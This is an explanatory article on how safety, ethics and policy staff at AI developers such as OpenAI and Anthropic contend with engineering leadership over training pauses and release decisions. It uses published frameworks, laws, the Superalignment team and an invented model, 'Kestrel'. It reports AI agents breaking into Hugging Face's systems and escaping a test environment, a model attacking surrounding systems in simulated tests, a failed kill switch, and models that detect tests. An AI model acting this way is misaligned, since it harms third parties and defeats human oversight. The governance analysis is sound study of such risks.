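# Safety, ethics and policy staff inside AI companies and their conflicts with engineering leadership

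## Who the safety, ethics and policy staff are and what they try to influence

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), employ staff to foresee how a model might cause harm and advise their colleagues on what to do about it. Following that advice may mean slowing a training run or delaying a launch by weeks. The decision usually belongs to engineering leadership, meaning the research, engineering and product executives who control schedules, computing power and releases. The two groups often disagree. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. That same month, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) listed the company's head of ethics and head of safety systems among recent departures, though they may have left for reasons unrelated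 to such disagreements.

Safety staff research, test or limit dangerous behaviour and capabilities in the models, and they usually have technical training. Ethics staff work on fairness, social harm and responsible use. Policy staff write usage rules, study the effects of AI on society or deal with governments. The three groups produce different things and have to persuade different people.

### What they produce and whom they must persuade

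Alignment researchers, who are part of the safety staff, try to make models behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. They produce experiments, training methods and tests of behaviour. One such test grew out of an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then gave its models extremely hard security tasks in a simulation to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and that the newer model Astra never did. Such findings have no effect until someone changes the training, so alignment researchers have to convince the colleagues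 who run it, who also decide how much computing time safety experiments get.

Testers of dangerous capabilities study what a model could do for someone who meant harm, or could do unprompted. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team (a red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses) covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the team used Claude to scan the Firefox browser's code for vulnerabilities, then tested whether Claude could work out how to exploit them on its own. The testers' results help determine whether a model needs more protection under the company's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. The testers must persuade the executives who would pay for that protection.

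At OpenAI, a team named Preparedness has done this work. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team and divided its work by subject. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson denied this and said the leaders for each subject all report to the head of safety.

Ethics staff usually work in a responsible AI team. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) drew on interviews with 26 people who did such work at eight technology companies, 19 of whom were engineers or product and project managers. The interviewees measured the harms of products, advised on remedies, built tools and carried out internal audits, but they had no product of their own. One described a team with its own engineers, designers and product managers, and added, "We had all of that stuff, but we didn't have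 a product." Such a team has to seek changes from product managers elsewhere in the company, who control the time and money for work such as relabelling a flawed dataset, according to interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023).

Some policy staff write the rules on what customers may do with a model. At Anthropic they work in the Safeguards team with engineers, data scientists and people who investigate abuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives an example from the 2024 US election, when the team worked with an outside institute to find out when Claude might give outdated information, then added a banner directing users to an authoritative source. Few colleagues would object to a banner, but the harder requests go to the fine-tuning teams, who adjust a model's behaviour after its main training, and to product teams whose honest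 customers may be blocked by measures meant for criminals.

Policy researchers study what happens once people use the models. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team collected the hopes and fears of nearly 81,000 Claude users. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says the team's findings are used in new tests and changes to Claude's behaviour. Those changes depend on the people who train the model and build the products. Staff with different jobs can share a unit. In March 2026 Anthropic combined Societal Impacts, its economists and the Frontier Red Team into the Anthropic Institute, which had around 30 people according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

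Government-relations staff try to influence people outside the company, most obviously legislators. Anthropic's Public Policy team lists model transparency, export controls and protections for people who pay electricity bills among its topics. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. These staff also need the agreement of their own executives, who have to stand by a position once the company has taken it in public.

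### Reporting line, authority, standing and decoupling

How much influence this advice has depends partly on the adviser's reporting line, the chain of managers above their team. That chain determines who sets the team's pay, budget and priorities. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, according to a Wired report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

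Formal authority is a written right to decide, delay or block, not just to advise. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one example. When the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Standing is the weight that colleagues and executives give a person or team, whatever the written rules say. Dave, a trust-and-safety worker whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, would find out before a presentation which member of a product team had the most influence, to make sure that person attended. Standing can differ from authority. A famous researcher without a veto may be able to hold up a launch with one email, while a junior reviewer who has a veto may never dare to use it.

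Sociologists use the word decoupling for a lasting gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does, or between what it does and the results it claims to seek. An AI company might have the first kind of gap if some teams skip a fairness review that the company has promised for every model. It might have the second if every model gets its review but the products are the same as they would have been without it. Ali and colleagues, drawing on the organisational scholars Bromley and Powell, consider AI ethics especially prone to the second kind, because outcomes are hard to measure and a company that openly ignored its own policy would look bad. Ahlawat and colleagues point out that insiders may themselves believe the policy works when departments are isolated and nobody properly tracks outcomes.

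### An invented model, from training plan to monitoring

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that developers' policies typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after it. Staff can also give advice earlier, while training is still being planned. The company, model and figures in the following example are invented. A developer plans Kestrel, a model for writing and repairing software, and wants to start selling it in eight months.

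An alignment researcher reads the training plan and notices that Kestrel will run its own code on machines with an internet connection. She asks the engineers to cut the connection and schedule security tests every four weeks. This would occupy four engineers for two weeks, and no customer is waiting yet. Her request is hard to argue for because the harm she describes has not happened and perhaps never will. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics work failed to change products partly because speculative harms were difficult to communicate.

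The engineers turn her down and training begins. In the fourth month, a tester finds that the half-trained Kestrel can find flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks. Unlike her, he has evidence, but acting on it means stopping the run, rebuilding the machines and repeating part of the training. That wastes three weeks of expensive computing time and delays other projects that need the same chips.

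OpenAI's pause gives some idea of what is at stake. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI said the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

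A week before the hypothetical Kestrel model is due to launch, executives and reviewers hold a launch review to decide whether to release it. The responsible AI team, seeing the finished model for the first time, reports that it makes far more mistakes when users write in Bengali. The writer of the usage rules wants another month to build a detector for attack code, but the sales staff have already promised customers a date. Ethics staff at real companies told Ali and colleagues that product teams often consulted them only after a model was trained, which led to a scramble to fix problems before the deadline, if they could be fixed at all.

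A review can lead a company to add safeguards, delay a release or limit access, as well as to approve or reject it. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its testers found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. The company built new detection methods before the launch, with an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then planned to limit the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers at first.

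**Monitoring after release.** Six weeks after Kestrel goes on sale, the monitoring staff trace a string of break-ins at small clinics to accounts that use it. Withdrawing the feature would break products that thousands of customers have built on it, and would not recover the lost patient records.

A developer can make problems discovered late easier to deal with by letting its own employees use a model before customers do. OpenAI did this with a model for long-running tasks, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Internal use exposed failures that existing tests had missed, so the company paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. Ordering that pause would have been much harder if paying customers had been using the model.

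Kestrel's advisers were in an awkward position throughout, because their advice was easiest to follow when they had the least evidence for it. By the time an executive who waited for proof had it, acting on the advice would be very hard.

### Why the interests differ

This can happen without anyone being careless or cynical. Most of the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' interviews described product teams as agreeable. "No one was antagonistic to it," one said of her suggestions, but there was pressure to get the product out. Leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind, and companies judge teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users. A manager who holds Kestrel back for a month has to explain the missed date at the next performance review.

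She has very little to weigh against that date, because a prevented harm leaves nothing to count. If the engineers had cut Kestrel's internet connection in the first month and prevented a break-in during training, nobody would have known that a break-in was coming. The accounts would show two weeks of four engineers' time and no return on it. An intern at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that his team had to find concrete evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its AI products unrestrained than by restraining them. He did not think he saw any such evidence while he was there.

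Safety staff have a blind spot too, because their managers will rarely blame them for a benefit that arrives a month late. The customers whose software Kestrel would have repaired in that month are as hard to identify as the people who were spared a break-in. Some drawbacks of caution are easy to see, though. OpenAI warned users that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defending systems against attack.

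These staff also have less time to argue. In the memo announcing OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly, while the demands on safety kept growing. According to PYMNTS, he concluded that safety work should move closer to model development. Other people draw the opposite conclusion from the same pressures.

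### Three views of how to organise the work

Some argue that safety staff should form an independent team that reports outside the research and product organisation it reviews and has the power to block a release. Others would embed safety staff in engineering, under the same managers as the people who build the models, and leave the final decision to executives. Still others doubt that any internal arrangement can withstand competition. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contains a similar remark, that how long and how strongly the laboratories held back would depend partly on market pressure.

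## Who has the formal power to delay or stop a model

Under the rules that large AI developers have published, safety staff mostly advise the executives who decide. Anthropic came closest to an exception in 2025, when its policy required a designated safety official and the chief executive to decide together. At OpenAI, the chief executive can release a model against the advice of the company's safety committee, or without waiting for that advice.

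### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets the company's rules for models that could help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or speeding up AI research. It has two thresholds for each of these areas. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards while it is still in development.

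OpenAI has been rewriting its 2025 Preparedness Framework since at least August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In May 2026 it had published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of who decides on a release. When announcing the companion, OpenAI (2026) called the 2025 framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

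Suppose that OpenAI had built Kestrel, the invented model that can turn software flaws into attacks. Staff would first set a warning score and run automated tests. They would put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything odd that might affect how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group could conclude that Kestrel was or was not High, or ask for slower work, such as attacks on the model by human experts. The group also considers how reliable the tests were, so a score above the warning level would not be enough to classify Kestrel as High.

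Kestrel would probably count as High, since OpenAI's description of that level includes a model that automates the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities. Staff would then write a Safeguards Report listing the ways Kestrel could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well the protection worked in tests and how much risk remained. The report would cover the missing detector for attack code. The group could recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and suggest other conditions, such as selling Kestrel only to customers the company had vetted. OpenAI tells the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

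The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Kestrel could therefore go on sale on the promised date with no detector. It could also go on sale before the group had finished its review. OpenAI made this explicit by adding that the group cannot "filibuster".

Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, for one-year terms. A member who argued hard against releasing Kestrel in March might need the same executives to reappoint them in June. The published framework does not name the members. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete in April 2025 that the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, and said she decided which safeguards were necessary.

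The group does make a few decisions itself. It approves the descriptions of how a model might cause severe harm, which are the basis for the thresholds, and it settles doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model. Coverage can matter a good deal, as when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because, it said, the model was not a frontier model.

Many of the harms that worry ethics and policy staff never enter this process. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The responsible AI team's finding that Kestrel makes more mistakes in Bengali falls far below that threshold. In 2025 OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, leaving it to usage rules and investigations of abuse. The 2026 companion document sets a lower threshold, which includes a single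 incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The chief executive would have the final say on this decision too.

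### What OpenAI's board can do

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive and can demand reports from management and review its decisions. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the commercial company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and several senior staff sat on it when the company created it in May 2024. By September, Altman had left and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure to raise money more easily. Paul Christiano,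 who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, has since joined the committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

This gives people outside management the power to stop a model, and Kolter does not owe his seat to the executives whose decisions he reviews. But the framework does not require a launch to wait for the committee. If executives released Kestrel on a Monday and the committee objected on Friday, customers and criminals would already have had access to it for four days. Directors may also hesitate to oppose a chief executive whom staff and investors support. Altman had that support when the board dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within days.

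The role of OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council is less clear. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, addressed the council, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee as bodies responsible for overseeing safety. They did not explain the council's powers or membership, and neither of OpenAI's two frameworks gives the council a role in release decisions.

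### Stopping a model during training

The Preparedness Framework is mainly about releases, but its most drastic rule is that if a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model to reach any Critical threshold.

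Research managers have also gained other ways to stop work. When OpenAI paused training in August, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that teams could not proceed with their workloads until their training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Glaese's job combines research and safety, so the order came from inside the research organisation.

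In late September OpenAI proposed a more regular check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no large reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documents. Ideally these would amount to a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, about how risky an activity is. Aircraft makers and nuclear plant operators already write safety cases, but OpenAI cautioned that it could not yet make its own as rigorous.

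By November the company had built part of this into its computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) described a system called Control Room that gives each research job an identification number. Before a model produces any output for a job, the computers check whether the job still has permission to run. Jobs in which a model acts as an agent need a link to an approved safety case. If a monitoring system triggers the end of a job, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job loses permission to run.

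Such a system could have changed what happened with Kestrel. The alignment researcher who wanted its internet connection cut had to persuade engineers who were free to refuse. If the run had needed an approved safety case, the burden of persuasion would have fallen on the engineers instead. How much this helps depends on who approves the case and whether that person is also responsible for finishing training on time.

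OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the idea to every stage of a model's life. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, wording that does not require the group to see every decision. OpenAI cited its decision to withhold the model GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of taking more time to meet its standards. Outsiders often cannot tell who makes such decisions. After OpenAI slowed work on the original Astra in August, TNW noted that the company had not said who made that decision.

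### Anthropic's safety officer and its trust

Anthropic's safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer was responsible for ensuring that the company designed the policy well and followed it. The officer's duties included approving decisions to train or release models, checking that enough resources went to implementing the policy, and notifying the board of serious breaches. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, had held the role since October 2024.

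Under those rules, staff tested a model and wrote a report on whether it had reached a dangerous level of capability. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision together. If they chose to release the model, they first had to send their decision, the report and the feedback from colleagues to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic.

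Read literally, this let a single safety official block a release by refusing to agree. But the policy had no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the official and the chief executive, who might have tried to replace the official or take the matter to the board. Kaplan is also hard to compare with an independent reviewer. As a co-founder who leads research, he has far more standing than a compliance officer hired from outside, and more reason to want the models finished.

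The trustees' power is indirect. They can elect and remove directors, eventually a majority of the board, but the 2025 policy did not let them veto a model. It entitled them to see release decisions and to advise on policy changes, which the board had to approve. If they thought a release was reckless, they could complain to the directors and, in time, replace them.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. The 2025 arrangement is therefore an example of how a company can share a decision between a chief executive and a safety official, but it doesn't establish what rules bind Anthropic now.

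### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Under the second version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in February 2025, staff who found that a model had reached a warning level had to draw up a response plan. One or more corporate bodies, such as the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council, then had to review and approve the plan. These committees could refuse, so they had more power than OpenAI's advisory group. But the framework did not list their members, so it is hard to tell whether safety staff or product executives would win a vote. Google DeepMind published a third version that September.

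Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 gave the decision on whether a model could go ahead to the executives responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Staff had to send them a recommendation arguing that safeguards had reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweighed the remaining risk. The executives could refuse, but they were senior managers themselves, and staff who disagreed with them had no separate vote.

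Meta published its Frontier AI Framework the same month. Under it, research and product teams assessed the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines where needed, and a leadership team then approved the model or asked for more tests or safeguards. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 made particular employees responsible for particular risks, but did not specify who approved a release or who could overrule that person.

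The table compares these documents, which companies revise often, as they stood in 2025. "Not stated" means only that the framework did not specify the point.

| Company and document | Who advises | Who decides | Can a safety official block alone? | Who appoints and removes that official? | Route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | No | Leadership appoints the group and its chair; removal not stated | Board committee reviews decisions; board can reverse them |
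| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Apparently, by withholding agreement | Not stated | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision before release |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 2 (February 2025) | Staff who write the response plan | Corporate councils | Not stated for any individual | Not stated | Not stated |
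| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Only if those executives count as safety officials | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | No such power stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Employees responsible for particular risks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

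The column on appointments may matter as much as the one on vetoes, because an official who blocks a launch risks their job if the chief executive can dismiss them immediately. None of the six documents gives such an official a fixed term and protection from removal.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and how its internal governance ensures that these reviews happen.

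The legislature let companies choose who makes the final decision. A company that breaks its own published rules risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives those rules more force than a voluntary promise. But OpenAI's published rules allow its chief executive to override the Safety Advisory Group. The law may even discourage vetoes, because a company that gave a safety official a veto in its published rules could be penalized for ignoring it, a risk OpenAI avoids by making its group advisory.

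New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance behind it. Neither state requires them to give the release decision to any particular person or group.

The European Union sets out in more detail how a company should organise itself. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter must say who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who independently checks that it is sound. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. METR (2025) drafted a sample framework for companies to adapt, with a separate section on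 responsibility for risk. Meta declined to sign the code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

For Europe, OpenAI assigns oversight to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI must submit important changes to its Frontier Governance Framework to them and to the Safety and Security Committee, and must publish the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. The European code does not require OpenAI to give the Irish directors, or a risk officer, a veto over a launch.

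Courts may impose more than these laws do. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under the state's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky. OpenAI responded that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem and that it had strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

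### What the written rules leave out

A reviewer with authority still needs time to find problems. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly, but it sets no minimum period for an ordinary review. The company relies on automated tests partly because it releases models more often than before. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions were not very fair and that the company's practices remained rigorous. If Kestrel's tests need three weeks and the launch is in one, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a two-week delay, but leadership can launch anyway.

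Reviewers also depend on what other people tell them. A former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed", so the employee could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it. Sometimes nobody in the company has the information. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that its agents had escaped their test environment. According to the complaint, the company claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are right, a veto would have done little good in those weeks, because its holder would not have known there was anything to stop.

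To let more people scrutinise its work, OpenAI announced in November that four outside organisations would send in embedded evaluators, with access meant to be close to an employee's. Depending on the assessment, they may see material including unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of the four, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

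The assessors' access has limits that would hinder an investigation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she compared this to being an employee who may discuss company information only with approved colleagues. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. A tester who suspects that managers have toned down a report would still find it hard to tell an assessor informally, because the assessor may have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone not on the approved list.

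OpenAI promises to keep a written record of the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. The company also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, and the 2026 companion document requires it to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Neither document requires the chief executive to record that he rejected the group's advice, or why.

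If OpenAI had released Kestrel against a recommendation to wait, an employee could have found out by asking for the summary and comparing it with the launch date. A customer who read the published reasons might have found a careful case for release and no mention that the company's own reviewers had opposed it.

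## The case for independent safety staff with the power to block

A reviewer who depends on the person under review has a reason to soften bad news. Suppose the tester who found that Kestrel could attack software worked for the research lead who had promised to finish its training on time. She would set his pay, decide on his promotion and approve his team's budget. To keep her happy without falsifying anything, he could call an alarming score preliminary or accept a colleague's suggestion that the test was unrealistic. His report would then give the executives no reason to stop.

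Developers often test their own models during training. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023), a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, warns that developers might play down worrying results, consciously or not, because they have strong incentives to release quickly. Schuett expects a similar bias when companies apply their safety frameworks. If a framework requires a pause whenever safeguards are inadequate, and a pause would be extremely costly, everyone involved has a strong reason to find the safeguards adequate.

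Independence makes an honest report more likely, but executives can still ignore it. They will be tempted to if ignoring it has no consequences for them and the launch is a week away. A veto would make them wait until the reviewer agreed. It would also give engineers a reason to listen much earlier. The engineers who refused to cut Kestrel's internet connection could do so safely because the alignment researcher had no say over the launch. If they had known that her team would have to approve the model seven months later, they might have set aside the two weeks.

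Wrongly releasing a model is also harder to correct than wrongly holding it back. If a reviewer wrongly holds Kestrel back, the company can release it a month later. If executives wrongly release it, they can cut off access but cannot undo the break-ins, and if they have published the model for anyone to download, they cannot take it back at all. That is a reason to leave doubtful cases to someone whose pay does not depend on the launch date.

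### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there, led the team. OpenAI warned in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that such systems could lead to human extinction, and gave itself four years to solve the problem. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

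Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its teams' computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews. According to Kahn's sources, executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published some research, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

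Tech Brew reported that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

The promise was so vague that it is hard to say exactly when OpenAI broke it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year. If OpenAI had owned 10,000 chips in July 2023 (an invented figure), the first reading would have given the team 2,000 of them throughout, and the second 500. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem, not to the team alone, and said it expected many teams to contribute, so executives could have counted other teams' work towards the total.

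With no firm number to cite, the team relied on Sutskever's standing. In November 2023, as a director of OpenAI, he voted to dismiss Sam Altman. When the staff rebelled, he said he deeply regretted it. After Altman returned, Sutskever stepped down from the board and never came back to work, although he did not formally leave the company until the following May. Kahn's sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Five of them said the team's shortage of chips grew worse after November, while another said it had existed from the start.

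Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on 17 May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power, which made its research increasingly difficult. Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by asking OpenAI's employees to make the cultural change he thought the company needed.

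OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that they would move to other work in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future models safe. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes was open to the change but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether safety would get enough priority. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August. OpenAI later closed other safety teams.

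Executives could refuse the Superalignment team chips, and then experiments that might have produced unwelcome findings never took place. No executive had to overrule the team's findings. Control of resources is therefore a form of authority, and neither a famous leader nor a public promise protected the team from it. An independent team would need its own budget, preferably a fixed amount of computing power that research managers could not take back.

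Kahn's sources spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, although Leike's public complaint supports their account of the shortage. The team did long-term research and did not review launches, so its experience is a better argument for an independent budget than for a veto.

### David Robinson's call for redundancy

David Robinson left OpenAI in 2026 after three and a half years, during which he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the company's culture was broken, a complaint that a bigger research budget would not have answered. He wrote that as OpenAI moved from one launch to the next, it was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is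 needed", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. He thinks this worked well for chatbots but is far too risky for agents that can act in the world without supervision. His examples included the attack on Hugging Face and a more recent incident in which a kill switch failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

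David Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he described an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Airlines have other safeguards to keep one mistake like this from causing a disaster. He said AI companies do not yet have that kind of infrastructure.

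Robinson also argued that regulations and new laws would not be enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His view carries some weight because he had led the writing of OpenAI's own rules and then seen how people worked under them. But he told WBOI that governments could make redundancy an expectation, which would still leave engineers and managers to build it. OpenAI responded to the essay by saying that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

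The comparison with airports supports independent reviewers because a second check adds little if it fails for the same reason as the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss one dangerous flaw in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same flaw only about once in a hundred cases (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). But if both answer to a manager who wants to launch, and both play down the same awkward results, both may miss a flaw as often as once in ten cases, and the second reviewer would then catch nothing that the first missed.

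Two reviewers with separate reporting lines can still share weaknesses. Robinson himself warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently in real use. If a model detected both reviewers' tests, the results could mislead both of them.

### Three lines of defence

Many companies, especially in finance, organise their checks under a scheme called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts it for AI developers.

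The managers who build the product are the first line and are responsible for its risks. In an AI laboratory, that responsibility would start with the lead researcher on a project and end with an executive such as the chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against dividing this responsibility between executives, because that can dilute it.

Risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff make up the second line. They provide expertise the first line lacks, and monitor and challenge its work. A chief risk officer is accountable for the whole process and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Schuett would generally not give the second-line role to a company's existing safety, ethics and policy teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk.

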